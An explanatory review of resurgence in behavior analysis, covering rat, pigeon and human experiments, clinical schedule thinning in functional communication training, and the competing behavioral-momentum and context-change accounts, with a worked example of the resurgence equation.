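# Resurgence: why an old behavior returns when its replacement is no longer reinforced

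## The basic experiment and how often the old behavior returns

Resurgence is the return of an old behavior after the behavior that replaced it stops being rewarded. An animal or a person first learns to do one thing for a reward. That behavior then stops producing the reward while a second behavior starts producing one, and the first fades. If the second behavior later loses its reward too, or is rewarded much less, the first tends to return, even though it still produces no reward. *Six Reasons Why Applied Behavior Analysts Should Know About Resurgence* (St. Peter, 2015) lists demonstrations in rats, pigeons, hens, Siamese fighting fish and people. Resurgence is of practical interest mostly because of its relevance to treatment. Therapists often treat self-injury or aggression by withholding whatever the behavior used to get and rewarding a better behavior instead, but few families can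 keep up those rewards at the rate the therapist began with.

### One experiment, phase by phase

Frye, Rung and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous nicotine exposure does not affect resurgence of alcohol seeking in rats*, ran a fairly typical version with twelve rats that had already taken to drinking alcohol. In Phase 1 the rats could press a lever for it. After a varying number of presses, ten on average, a dipper came up with a tenth of a milliliter of 20% alcohol, and the rats pressed at a high rate. This is reinforcement: a consequence that makes the behavior producing it more frequent. Pressing that lever is the old response. (The literature calls it the target response, or R1.)

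In Phase 2 the lever stopped delivering alcohol. A chain now hung in the chamber, and pulling it produced chocolate pellets, at first for every pull and then for about every four pulls. Over ten days the rats pressed the lever less and pulled the chain more. Psychologists use the word extinction both for withholding the reinforcer that a behavior used to produce and for the decline that follows. Chain pulling is the replacement, which researchers call the alternative response, or R2.

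In Phase 3, which lasted three sessions, the lever still gave no alcohol and the chain no longer gave pellets. The rats went back to pressing the lever, and this increase in pressing is the resurgence. Half of the rats had an implanted pump that supplied nicotine, because Frye and colleagues suspected that nicotine would make the resurgence larger. It made no detectable difference, though with only six rats in each group, a small effect would probably have been missed.

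By the end of the second phase, pressing the lever had produced no reinforcement for ten days, and it still produced none in the third. The only change was that the rats' replacement behavior stopped producing reinforcement too.

Frye and colleagues reinforced their rats according to the number of responses they made. Many resurgence experiments instead use a variable-interval (VI) schedule, in which a reinforcer becomes available after a varying wait with a stated average, and the next response collects it. On VI 10 s, a rich schedule, a pellet becomes available about every ten seconds, while VI 120 s is a lean schedule. In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (2025), one group of ten rats had 25 sessions of pressing a lever on VI 10 s. In the half-hour sessions that followed, pressing that lever produced no food, and pressing a second lever was reinforced on VI 10 s, which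 allowed up to about 180 pellets a session. Experimenters like VI schedules because pressing very fast produces hardly more food than pressing steadily, so they can set how much food an animal gets without also determining how fast it responds.

### Early experiments, and what they had to rule out

The idea of resurgence predates the basic experiment. Epstein (2015), in *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence*, dates its first formulation to the early 1900s, after which it nearly vanished from the scientific literature. Freud's notion of regression was similar in some ways, but Freud tied it to childhood and to a mechanism in the psyche. The psychologist Clark Hull came closer in 1934. He trained rats to run down a 20-foot alley for food and then down a 40-foot one, and when the food stopped, the rats tended to halt at the 20-foot mark. But this is not clear evidence of resurgence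 because, as Epstein (1985) points out in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, a number of the rats had been stopping halfway before the food stopped.

Justin Carey seems to have reported the first experiment with something like the modern design in 1951. *On Justin P. Carey's Reinstatement of Previously Learned Responses* (Lattal and Wacker, 2015) reprints the abstract, but the Columbia University library reported the dissertation that followed missing. Carey gave each of 12 rats 3,000 food pellets over 48 days. Six rats first earned pellets for "double" presses on a bar, with the permitted gap between the two presses shrinking from five minutes to a quarter of a second, about as fast as a rat can press. They then earned pellets for single presses. The other six had the same training in the opposite order. All the rats then had 15 days in which presses earned no food.

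The rats that had finished on singles made few fast doubles at the start of the foodless period, but their share of doubles rose to a peak on about the sixth day before falling. The old habit had returned when the new one stopped producing food, even though the old one was harder. The other group shifted from doubles to singles, which could also be a return to the old habit, or could just mean that rats drift toward whatever takes less effort. By the end, both groups were making mostly singles.

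Carey's design doesn't rule out two more ordinary explanations. Extinguished behavior might return on its own after a while, regardless of what happens to the replacement. Or an animal that stops getting food might try many different responses, including the old one.

In 1970, Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath tested whether an old response returns after extinction if there was never a replacement. *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) summarizes their experiments. The old response did not return in animals that had no replacement, but it did in animals that had earned reinforcers for a replacement and then lost them, so the loss matters. The experiments also showed a reason to use a replacement, since the old response declined faster when the animals had another way to earn reinforcers. In a later series, from 1975, the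 return was about as strong whether the replacement resembled the old response (two levers) or not (a lever and a spigot to lick).

Epstein's experiment with six pigeons addressed the second explanation. Each bird faced two keys, the disks that pigeons peck in such experiments. Epstein rewarded pecks on one key on a VI schedule for at least eleven sessions, then withheld food for one to twelve hour-long sessions. Next, Epstein rewarded an unrelated action, such as turning or raising a wing, 20 times and then stopped all food. The new action faded within 21 to 195 seconds, and all six birds went back to pecking the key that had once produced food. The six birds together pecked the other key, which had never produced food, only once in ten minutes of observation. Pigeons that were merely frustrated, or trying things at random, would have pecked both keys.

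(Epstein finished extinguishing the old response before introducing the replacement. Most later experimenters do the two together. St. Peter's review finds resurgence either way.)

In another of Epstein's experiments, a pigeon earned food by pecking the right-hand key of three, on a variable-interval 1-min schedule, and then by pecking the center key instead. By the tenth session of the new arrangement it had completely stopped pecking the right key. Then all food stopped. For forty minutes the bird pecked rapidly at the center key and left the right one alone. Just as its center pecking began to slow, it turned to the right key, which it pecked nearly 900 times in the last twenty minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never produced food, seven times in the hour. Three other birds gave the same result.

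Epstein thought people return to old behaviors in this way all the time. If a doorknob that has always turned gets stuck, a person will twist it harder, lift it, push down on it, pound on the door, kick it and shout. Epstein added that the principle describes what happens but does not explain it. Later explanations differ on whether the old response kept its strength all along, whether losing the replacement's reward acts as a change of surroundings, or whether the learner chooses between the two responses based on how each has been rewarded.

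Experiments now commonly include a control response that is never reinforced, and in animals the old response usually returns at a much higher rate than the control. Results with people are less consistent. In one experiment that St. Peter describes, participants looked after a baby doll while a recording of a crying infant played. At first one kind of care, such as rocking or feeding, stopped the crying, later another kind did, and finally nothing did. The participants then went back to the first kind and spent more time on it than on a kind that had never worked. But in other laboratory work, with neurotypical adults and arbitrary tasks, the old response has risen no more than one that was never reinforced, and the adults kept making all of their responses throughout the test. Lengthening the training or the extinction phase did not change this. Perhaps adults talk themselves through the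 task and deliberately try every response.

Sometimes the old response doesn't return. Two participants in *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* (2025) kept making the old response through Phase 2, at rates similar to those in Phase 1, while they learned new ways to ask for what they wanted. When every response stopped working, both kept trying the new requests, and neither made the old response in three sessions. Two people are a small sample, but their results are a reason not to treat resurgence as automatic. The evidence that learners return specifically to a previously reinforced response is strong for rats and pigeons but weaker for human adults in a laboratory.

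### What comes back

The returning behavior looks a lot like the original, even in small details. Trask and colleagues collect several examples. Rats whose schedule led them to press faster in Phase 1 also pressed more when the behavior returned. Reed and Morgan (2006) taught rats three different sequences of presses, one after another, and then stopped rewarding the third. The first sequence came back most, even though the rats had learned the second more recently.

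The timing of the old behavior also returns. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first response after a set wait earns a reward, and animals learn to pause after each reward and then speed up. Cançado and Lattal (2011) trained this pattern with a five-second wait, extinguished it while reinforcing a second response, and then stopped reinforcing the second response. The pattern reappeared even though neither response was being rewarded.

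The old behavior also returns in its old locations. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, describe an experiment by Diaz and colleagues in which rats faced a row of seven levers and only presses on the middle one were reinforced. The rats pressed the middle lever most and the others less with distance. In Phase 2, lever pressing was no longer reinforced, but pulling a chain was. When chain pulling also stopped being reinforced, lever pressing rose for a while, and the presses were spread over the seven levers much as they had been in training. Extinction by itself tends to make responses more scattered. Benavides and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which rats poked their noses into a long slot for food, and the pokes clustered while food came and scattered when it stopped. The return to the old distribution is therefore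 hard to explain as agitation.

An old behavior can serve a new purpose when it returns. Epstein describes a pigeon that had learned to push a small box toward a green target and, separately, to peck a metal plate for food. By then it was ignoring the box. When Epstein and a colleague moved the plate out of reach behind a clear wall with a gap at the bottom, the bird stretched for it, fussed, and after about a minute and a half pushed the box under the wall until it touched the plate. No one had trained it to push the box there. One bird is thin evidence, although two more later performed similarly.

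Drug seeking returns in the same way as food seeking. Trask and colleagues cite an experiment by Quick and colleagues (2011) in which rats pressed a lever for infusions of cocaine. The researchers then disconnected the lever and rewarded the rats with food pellets for poking their noses into a hole. When the pellets stopped, the rats returned to the cocaine lever, which still delivered nothing. Alcohol seeking also returned in Frye's rats.

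These experiments partly resemble contingency management, a treatment for drug addiction in which patients earn vouchers for drug-free urine samples. Drug use can return when the vouchers end. But Trask and colleagues note that a patient who goes back to the drug gets the drug, while the rat gets nothing for pressing the lever. They argue that the laboratory procedure is a better match for a treatment used with children.

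### In the clinic

That treatment is functional communication training. Much severe problem behavior gets children something they want. Children who hit their own heads, for example, may get attention from adults or escape a task they hate. The therapist first tests what the behavior gets the child, then teaches a request that gets the same thing, such as handing over a picture card. The therapist grants the request every time and does not reward the problem behavior.

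The early results tend to be very good. In 25 applications of the treatment at one university clinic, destructive behavior fell by an average of 92%. But no parent can grant every request all day, so the therapist then thins the schedule, usually by adding signaled periods in which requests don't work and lengthening them. These phases closely match those of the laboratory experiment. The problem behavior is reinforced before treatment, only the request is reinforced during treatment, and neither is reinforced during parts of thinning. Resurgence can occur even when reinforcement for the request is only reduced. St. Peter cites a laboratory experiment and a treatment study that each cut the rate of reinforcement twelvefold, and both produced some resurgence. Smaller cuts have produced less resurgence.

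Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, reviewed the records of those same 25 applications to see how often destructive behavior resurged. The patients were 20 children and young people aged 2 to 19, most with an intellectual disability. Destructive behavior resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 applications (76%) and at 47 of the 111 individual thinning steps (42%). It resurged in all eight applications where the behavior had served to escape demands.

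Briggs and colleagues compared the first three sessions after a thinning step with the last five before it, and scored resurgence if any of the three had a higher rate than all of the five. This rule is lenient. If thinning had no effect and the behavior just varied randomly from session to session, the highest of the eight sessions would still fall among the last three 37.5% of the time (three in eight). That chance would be lower, perhaps much lower, if many sessions tied at zero. Compared with 37.5%, resurgence in 42% of steps is not impressive. The 76% figure for applications is unimpressive for the same reason, since an average application had four or five steps and resurgence in one was enough to count.

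The size of the increases is better evidence. At steps where the behavior returned, its rate in the worst session averaged 13% of the pre-treatment rate before the step and 66% after it. Using only the worst sessions, and only steps already scored as increases, exaggerates the contrast, but noise alone seems unlikely to produce a fivefold increase. In 6 of the 19 applications with a return, the behavior reached or exceeded its average pre-treatment level.

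In *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*, Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 33 autistic patients at an outpatient clinic. Some therapists had thinned gradually, lengthening the periods without reinforcement by five seconds to a minute at a time. Others had tried the final goal early, for example eight minutes out of ten without reinforcement, seen how long the patient coped, and started thinning from there. Problem behavior resurged in 9 of 13 applications with gradual thinning (69%) and in 15 of 25 with the other method (60%). An earlier study by the same group had found resurgence in 16 of 18 applications with gradual thinning and 13 of 24 with the other method. Fifteen patients were in both studies, so the second is only partly an independent test.

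Strohmeier and colleagues also counted how often a return was bad enough to matter, meaning that the behavior no longer met the 80% reduction clinicians usually aim for. Across both methods, 47 of the 66 returns they scored were that bad. Even so, 32 of the 38 applications ended with the behavior down by at least 80%. Their scoring rule is about as lenient as the one Briggs and colleagues used, and neither study has a comparison group whose schedule stayed rich. Most families who go through thinning will probably have at least one period when the behavior gets worse, but how much of this the thinning causes is less certain than the percentages suggest.

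### Lapse and relapse

In every case that Briggs and colleagues examined, the behavior increased temporarily, then decreased as treatment continued. Researchers have tended to call this relapse, but Brown (2025) argues in *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* that they should stop. Brown proposes borrowing a distinction from research on drug use, where a lapse can mean a first use after abstinence and a relapse a return to regular use. In Brown's usage, a lapse is a temporary increase that passes if everyone keeps to the treatment, while a relapse is severe and prolonged and happens because the consequences of the behavior have changed.

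Resurgence would then be one kind of lapse among several:

- Renewal is the return of an extinguished behavior when the surroundings differ from those in which it was extinguished. Brown cites a review of clinical records that found it in 45 of 67 cases, after changes such as a new room or a new caregiver.
- Spontaneous recovery is a return after time away from extinction, as Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, define it.
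- Reinstatement is a return that the old reinforcer or its cues set off, as when experimenters in *Oxytocin Differentially Affects Sucrose Taking and Seeking in Male and Female Rats* gave free sucrose to rats that had stopped pressing for it.

A lapse can turn into a relapse, usually because someone reinforces the old behavior again. For example, a child starts hitting again when reinforcement is sparse, and a tired parent gives in. Brown holds that when other people supply the reinforcer, a lapse cannot become a relapse unless one of them departs from the treatment. That may well be right, but it is close to being true by definition. Briggs and colleagues saw the old behavior return and then fade, but this was in therapy rooms with highly trained staff, and they warned that parents at home might find it harder not to give in. Even a temporary return can be harmful, since, as Brown says,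 one instance of eye gouging can do serious damage.

Relapse can also occur without a lapse in treatment. Brown describes a patient whose severe self-injury fell by 99.9% with treatment and stayed very low for 32 months. It then rose abruptly and stayed elevated for the next 12 months, although the staff had not changed what they were doing and no replacement behavior had lost its reward. Brown suggests this happened because the patient had got used to a punishing stimulus.

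## First view: the old response keeps its strength

A rat that has stopped pressing a lever that no longer produces food can start pressing it again, without retraining, when the replacement response is no longer reinforced. This suggests that the rat had not unlearned the pressing. One explanation is that the old response was still strong at the end of Phase 2 and the replacement was only suppressing it. Researchers have developed this idea in two ways. Harold Leitenberg and colleagues proposed in 1970 that the replacement protects the old response from extinction. Timothy Shahan and Mary Sweeney proposed in 2011 that the rewards for the replacement make the old response more persistent.

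### Response prevention

In Leitenberg's account, known as response prevention, extinction happens when an animal makes a response, gets nothing, and learns that the response no longer works. A rat that spends Phase 2 pressing a second lever presses the first one less, so it has fewer chances to learn that the first lever no longer produces food. When the second lever also stops producing food, the rat goes back to the first, which, as far as it has learned, might still work.

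The premise has some independent support. Trask and colleagues cite evidence from Rescorla (1993) that animals learn extinction better when conditions keep them responding at a high rate. Leitenberg's own group also tested the account against a rival explanation in *Recovery of extinction responding in rats following discontinuation of reinforcement* (Rawson, Leitenberg and colleagues, 1977), and concluded that response prevention best explained the return of the old behavior.

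If they were right, animals that make many unrewarded responses in Phase 2 should show little resurgence. Later experiments don't support this prediction. Trask and colleagues report that one group of rats in an abstinence experiment by Bouton and Schepers (2014) made an average of 597 unrewarded presses in the first session of Phase 2 alone. The group later showed strong resurgence. (Other counts from the same laboratory range from about 400 presses over a whole extinction phase to more than 1,000.) After several hundred failures, a rat is probably not in much doubt. Still, nobody knows how many failures full extinction takes, so a raw count can't show that extinction was complete.

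A comparison with rats that had no replacement is more informative. In an experiment by Winterbauer and Bouton (2010, Experiment 2), one group could earn food on a second lever on a VI 30 s schedule throughout Phase 2, while another group had only extinction. The rats with the second lever gave up the old response more slowly, so the replacement is unlikely to have kept them from trying it. When the second lever stopped producing food, they pressed the old lever more than the extinction-only rats did, whereas response prevention implies that they should have pressed it less.

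The results from Epstein's six pigeons are also hard to reconcile with the account, because the birds went through extinction before any replacement could interfere, and they still returned to pecking.

Trask and colleagues accept that response prevention might still contribute to resurgence when the replacement is reinforced so heavily that the old response almost disappears, but they doubt that it is the main cause.

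### Behavioral momentum

Shahan and Sweeney built on behavioral momentum theory, which separates how fast an animal responds from how hard the responding is to disrupt. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (Nevin and Grace, 2000) compares response rate to the velocity of a moving body, with reinforcement supplying the equivalent of mass. More reinforcement makes responding harder to disrupt, just as a loaded truck is harder to stop than an empty one moving at the same speed.

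To measure resistance to change, researchers usually train an animal under two or more signals in the same session, such as a red and a green key light, each with its own rate of reinforcement. Then they disrupt the responding, for example by feeding the animal before a session. Nevin (1996) explains in *The Momentum of Compliance* that resistance is measured by comparing, for each signal, the response rate during the disruption with the rate just before it. Suppose a pigeon pecks 80 times a minute in red light and 50 times in green, and a meal before the session cuts both rates to 40. Pecking has fallen by half in red but only by a fifth in green, so it is more resistant to change in green, even though it was slower there to begin with. Both figures come from the same bird in the same session, so the comparison is usually quite reliable.

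Responding tends to be more persistent under a signal with richer reinforcement. This could be because the response itself has earned more food, or because more food has arrived while the signal was on. Nevin and colleagues (1990) separated these explanations by adding free food, which arrived regardless of what the bird did, under one of two signals. Pecking earned food at the same rate under both signals, but it was more persistent under the one with free food.

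In a second experiment, Nevin and colleagues used three signals. Under the first, pecking one key earned food at a low rate. Under the second, pecking that key earned food at the same low rate, but pecking a second key earned food too. Under the third, only pecking the first key earned food, at a rate equal to the combined rate from both keys under the second signal. Pecking on the first key was about as persistent when the extra food came from the second key as when all the food came from the first. This result matters most for resurgence because it means that rewards for one behavior can make a different behavior harder to get rid of.

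The theory explains these results with two separate kinds of learning. Response rate depends on how closely food is linked to the response, and free food weakens that link. Persistence depends on all the reinforcers the animal has received in the setting, whatever produced them. The animal learns to associate the setting with food, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a signal with food.

The extra reinforcers can differ in kind from the one the behavior earns. Trask and colleagues cite one experiment in which free milk made rats' lever pressing for food more persistent, and another in which free food did the same for responding for alcohol.

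In *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, Podlesnik and Shahan (2009) extended the idea from persistence to relapse. They added free reinforcers under one of two signals, then extinguished the response under both. Before extinction, the animals responded more slowly under the signal with the free reinforcers, but their responding under that signal was more resistant to extinction and came back more strongly in tests of resurgence, renewal and reinstatement.

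"More strongly" means relative to the rate before extinction, which was lower under the signal with free reinforcers. If an animal responds 40 times a minute under one signal and 80 under the other before extinction, then returns to 8 under both, the relative return is 20% under the first signal and 10% under the second. Some of the difference could come from the choice of measure. Momentum theorists use the relative measure because they treat response rate and persistence as different things, but a parent or therapist may care more about the absolute number of responses.

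### The resurgence equation

Momentum theorists had to explain extinction before they could explain resurgence. Nevin, McLean and Grace (2001) treated extinction as two disruptions. The response no longer produces the reinforcer, and the absence of reinforcers makes the setting different from the one in which the animal learned. An animal that used to get food every ten seconds should notice the second change more than one that got it every four minutes.

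Shahan and Sweeney extended the model to include the replacement behavior. In their version, reinforcing the replacement further disrupts the old response, which is why the old response fades quickly in Phase 2. But the reinforcers also arrive in the setting where the animal learned the old response, so they make that response more persistent. While the replacement is still reinforced, the disruption hides this added persistence.

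Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, give the equation in a form that Nevin and Shahan adapted for clinicians:

$$\frac{B_t}{B_0} = 10^{\,-t(c + dr + pR_a)/(r + R_a)^{0.5}}$$

The terms are:

- $B_t$ is the rate of the old response at time $t$, and $B_0$ is its average rate in Phase 1. The left side is therefore the share of the original rate that remains.
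- $t$ is the time since extinction of the old response began, here counted in sessions. It keeps growing through Phases 2 and 3.
- $r$ is the rate of reinforcement in Phase 1.
- $R_a$ is the rate of reinforcement for the replacement.
- $c$ is the disruption that comes from the old response no longer producing its reinforcer.
- $d$ sets how much disruption comes from the disappearance of the Phase 1 reinforcers. It multiplies $r$, so losing a rich schedule disrupts more than losing a lean one.
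- $p$ sets how much each unit of reinforcement for the replacement disrupts the old response.
- The exponent 0.5 is a square root. Four times as much reinforcement in the setting doubles the resistance to disruption.

The numerator of the fraction contains everything that suppresses the old response, and the denominator contains everything that makes it persist. When the fraction grows by one, responding falls to a tenth of its previous level.

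In Phase 3, the replacement is no longer reinforced, so $pR_a$ becomes zero in the numerator. $R_a$ stays in the denominator at its Phase 2 value because the animal has still received those reinforcers in that setting. Likewise, $r$ stays in the denominator long after Phase 1 has ended. Resurgence occurs in the model because the replacement's reinforcers stop disrupting the old behavior at once but still add to its persistence.

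Made-up but reasonable values show how large the effect can be. Suppose each response earns 120 reinforcers an hour (VI 30 s) while it is being reinforced, and $c$ = 1, $d$ = 0.001 and $p$ = 0.05. In Phase 2, the disruption per session is 1 + 0.12 + 6, or 7.12. The square root of 240 is about 15.5. After ten sessions, the fraction is 71.2 divided by 15.5, or about 4.6, and $10^{-4.6}$ is about 0.000025. A pigeon that used to peck 60 times a minute would then peck about once every eleven hours.

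In the next session, the replacement is no longer reinforced. The disruption per session drops from 7.12 to 1.12, and multiplying by eleven sessions gives 12.32. Dividing that by 15.5 gives about 0.8, so the old response jumps to 16% of its original rate, or nearly ten pecks a minute.

For an animal that never had a replacement, the disruption in session 11 is also 12.32, but the denominator is only the square root of 120, about 11, so its responding is at 7.5%. The table compares the two animals over time.

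| Session | With a replacement until session 10 | Extinction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 79% |
| 3 | 4% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.0025% | 9.5% |
| 11 | 16% | 7.5% |
| 13 | 11% | 4.7% |

The model thus reproduces the main findings of Leitenberg's early experiments, including that the old behavior did not return in animals that had no replacement behavior. When the old behavior does return, it fades over further sessions without reinforcement.

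The jump to 16% has two parts. Removing the disruption would by itself return the old response to 7.5%, its level without a replacement. The rest comes from the persistence that the replacement's reinforcers added. This second part is more troubling for treatment, because it means a patient who loses the replacement's rewards is worse off than one who never had them. Fisher and colleagues cite a study by Mace and colleagues in which people's destructive behavior was more persistent, and resurged more, after functional communication training with extinction than after extinction alone.

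One questionable feature of the equation is that it counts the loss of the Phase 1 reinforcers as a disruptive change in the situation but does not count the loss of the replacement's reinforcers in the same way. Adding a term for this second loss, with the same $d$, would lower the return in the example from 16% to about 13%. The difference is small, but there is no obvious theoretical reason to leave the term out.

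Another problem is that the equation can fit both faster and slower fading, depending on $p$. With $p$ = 0.05, the replacement makes the old response fade much faster, yet the rats in Winterbauer and Bouton's experiment gave it up more slowly when they had a replacement. The equation can reproduce that result if $p$ is below about 0.004 and the other values are unchanged. At $p$ = 0.003, for example, responding would be at about 11% after ten sessions and rise to 16% when the replacement was no longer reinforced. This flexibility makes the equation hard to refute with data from Phase 2. Phase 3 provides a better test because $p$ no longer affects the result.

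### What the model predicts

Fisher and colleagues derive three practical predictions. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has since compared treatments based on these predictions, separately and together, across 24 sets of clinical data.

Richer reinforcement of the old response in Phase 1 should lead to more resurgence. In the example, 30 reinforcers an hour would give a return of 12% in session 11, and 360 an hour would give 21%. This matters in the clinic because therapists commonly reward the problem behavior every time it occurs while they measure it before treatment. Fisher and colleagues suggest a leaner schedule. The prediction has a limit because the disruption from losing the Phase 1 reinforcers grows in proportion to $r$, while persistence grows only with a square root. With these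 values, the return starts to shrink once Phase 1 reinforcement passes about 760 an hour.

Richer reinforcement of the replacement should also increase resurgence, from about 10% at 30 reinforcers an hour to 27% at 360. But the richer schedule would reduce the old behavior faster, to 13% of its original rate after the first session of treatment, compared with 61% on the leaner schedule. Therapists usually grant every request at the start. This stops a child's head-hitting sooner but, if the model is right, makes it more likely to come back when requests go unanswered.

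Longer treatment should reduce resurgence, because $t$ multiplies all the disruption. In the example, if reinforcement of the replacement stopped after 20 sessions instead of 10, the return would be 3% instead of 16%, and after 30 sessions about 0.6%. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend continuing treatment after the problem behavior seems to have gone. The old response in the example is already down to 4% after three sessions, which is far too early to tell how much of it would return.

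## Second view: losing the replacement's reward is a change of context

In the momentum model, food for the replacement suppresses the old response much as a meal before the session would, and the animal learns nothing new about the old response. Mark Bouton and colleagues at the University of Vermont think instead that a rat whose lever stops producing food learns something new, roughly "don't press this lever here", where "here" includes all the conditions at the time. If a second lever was producing a pellet every thirty seconds, the pellets were part of those conditions. When the pellets stop, the context has in effect changed, and what the rat learned about not pressing no longer fully applies.

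### Renewal

The evidence starts with renewal, the return of extinguished behavior in different surroundings. Experimenters produce it by moving rats between boxes that look, feel and smell different, and they use three letters to show where training, extinction and the test took place:

- In ABA renewal, the rat learns to press in box A, goes through extinction in box B and returns to box A for the test.
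- In ABC renewal, the test is in a third box that is new to the rat.
- In AAB renewal, training and extinction both happen in box A, and only the test is somewhere new.

ABA renewal alone is weak evidence, because the rat earned its food in box A and the box itself might prompt pressing. But in AAB renewal the rat starts pressing again in a box where it has never earned a pellet, which suggests that the learning from extinction did not carry over from box A. This explanation requires the original learning to carry over to new places better than the learning from extinction does. Otherwise the rat wouldn't start pressing again in the new box.

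Trask and colleagues, who hold this view, note that ABA renewal occurs with food, alcohol and other drugs. They also count conditions inside the animal as contexts, including hunger, mood and the presence of a drug.

On this account, resurgence is most like ABC renewal. Food comes from the old lever in Phase 1, from the new lever in Phase 2, and not at all in Phase 3, so each phase is a different context. Rats that never had a replacement get no food in either Phase 2 or Phase 3, so their context doesn't change and the old response doesn't return. The account can also explain why the rats in Winterbauer and Bouton's experiment took longer to stop pressing the old lever when a second lever was producing food. Because food was still arriving, Phase 2 was more like Phase 1 for them than for rats that got none.

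### Food as a signal

This view depends on whether food can act as part of the surroundings. An animal can use food as a signal, as a driver uses a traffic light, although psychologists usually think of it as a reward.

Trask and colleagues describe an experiment by Ostlund and Balleine (2007) that separated the two roles. Just after a free delivery of food X, one response (say, pressing the left lever) earned food Y, and just after a free delivery of Y, a different response (pressing the right lever) earned X. The experimenters then extinguished both responses and gave free food again. Free X brought back left-lever pressing, which had followed free X in training, and free Y brought back right-lever pressing. If food worked only as a reward, free X should have brought back right-lever pressing, which had earned X. The effect persisted after a treatment that made the food less rewarding,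 so the animals probably weren't responding because they wanted more of what they had just eaten.

An older experiment by Bouton and colleagues (1993) used a tone in place of a lever. All the rats learned that the tone meant food, and later that it no longer did. One group also got free food between tones during the initial training, while the other got it only during extinction. In the final test, free food between tones made the first group respond more to the tone and the second group respond less. The effect of the free food depended on whether the rats had previously received it during training or extinction, which is difficult to explain if food simply excites or disrupts behavior.

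If the replacement's food works as a signal, it shouldn't matter whether the animal earns it. Winterbauer and Bouton (2010, Experiment 4) compared rats that earned food for every ten presses on the second lever with rats that got food at matching times whatever they did. Both groups later returned to the old lever about equally. In *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response-Independent Reinforcement*, Epstein and Skinner (1980) had already brought back a high rate of pecking in pigeons just by ending free food.

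### Grain and sucrose

If losing the food brings the old response back, then food that keeps arriving during the test should prevent the return, even if no response earns it. *Repeatability, recency, and response recovery* (Lieving and Lattal, 2003) reports that pigeons' old response did not resurge when free food, delivered at varying times, replaced the food they had been earning. But the momentum model predicts the same result, because in that model any food disrupts the old response.

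Bouton and Trask (2016) used two kinds of food to separate the two accounts. Half of their 24 rats earned grain pellets first and sucrose pellets later, and the other half earned them in the reverse order. For rats that began with grain, pressing one lever produced grain on a VI 30 s schedule for twelve half-hour sessions. For the next twelve sessions, that lever produced nothing, and pressing a second lever produced sucrose on the same schedule.

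In the test, neither lever produced food. Eight rats got no food. Another eight got free sucrose about every thirty seconds, the rate at which they had been earning it. The last eight got free grain at that rate.

The momentum model doesn't distinguish between kinds of food, so free pellets of either kind at the old rate should keep the term $pR_a$ unchanged. With the example values from the previous section, the old response would stay below 0.001% of its original rate. On the context account, only sucrose should prevent resurgence, because the rats learned not to press the old lever while they were getting sucrose, and they should press it again if they get grain instead.

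The table gives presses per minute on the old lever.

| Free food in the test | Last 5 min of Phase 2 | First 5 min of test | Context account predicts | Momentum model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.3 | Return | Return |
| Grain (the old lever's food) | 1.1 | 6.8 | Return | No return |
| Sucrose (the replacement's food) | 1.8 | 1.3 | No return | No return |

Sucrose, unlike grain, kept the old response down. The sucrose rats pressed the second lever 27 times a minute, slightly less often than the other two groups, so they weren't just too busy with it to make the old response.

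Trask and colleagues call these results "clear", which slightly overstates them. Each group had only eight rats. Over the first fifteen minutes of the test, the overall difference between the groups in how much pressing returned fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant in the first five minutes, as was the difference between grain and sucrose.

Another possible explanation of the grain result is that free grain prompted the rats to return to the old lever, because that lever used to produce grain. This effect, called reinstatement, would hide any disruption the grain was causing. Free grain did not raise pressing significantly above the level with no food, but the two effects might have offset each other.

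Trask, Keim and Bouton (2018) dealt with this by adding a third food. The rats had also earned it on the second lever, but not while the old response was being extinguished. It had never been earned on the old lever, so there was no particular reason to expect it to prompt pressing there. Free deliveries of this food still didn't reduce resurgence, but free deliveries of the food earned during extinction did. This is probably better evidence than the original experiment.

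Trask and Bouton (2016) tested whether the food from extinction would also reduce ordinary renewal. Rats pressed for one food in box A, then had extinction in box B with free deliveries of another. Back in box A, they resumed pressing, but they pressed less if they were given the food from extinction. The food from training did not have this effect. Rats tested in box B instead pressed more when the free food stopped than when it continued. Changing the box and removing the food each increased pressing, and the two effects were additive.

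Another of Bouton and Trask's experiments only partly fit the context account. There was no second lever, and one group of rats got free pellets of a new food during extinction. When those pellets stopped, the rats pressed more, as the context account predicts. The pellets had also slowed extinction, whereas the momentum model predicts that they would speed it up. But when these rats got the original food in the test, their pressing did not increase, although it had in the main experiment. Bouton and Trask suggested that the rats might have treated the two pellets as similar, or been wary of a food they hadn't seen in the box for eight days. These explanations are possible, but they weren't part of the prediction.

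People don't behave quite like the rats either. In *Discriminative properties of reinforcers modulate resurgence*, King, Spink and Falligant (2025) ran a version with human participants. Free deliveries of either reward reduced resurgence, though slightly less with the replacement's reward than with the original one. Perhaps people take any reward as a sign that the task still produces rewards, but this is a guess. So far, the finding that only the replacement's food suppresses the old response has fairly good support in rats, all from one laboratory, and not much in people.

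The signal doesn't have to be food. In later experiments at Vermont, a two-second tone came with every pellet that rats earned on the second lever. In the test the pellets stopped, and the rats returned to the old lever less if pressing the second one still produced the tone. They also pressed the second lever more, but the tone worked as well when it sounded regardless of what they did, so it probably wasn't working just by keeping them at that lever. A tone and light that had occurred in the same sessions as the pellets, but at unrelated times, made no detectable difference.

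Therapists have tried similar reminders with mixed success. *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal is sensitive to the level of association with extinction* (2025) cites a study by Culver and colleagues in which people afraid of public speaking practiced it in the presence of an unusual pen, a neon-green clipboard and a white laboratory coat. It was one of several studies in which reminders had modest effects or none. The suggested reason is that the reminders were only loosely connected to the treatment. The rats' indifference to the unpaired tone and light makes this explanation more believable.

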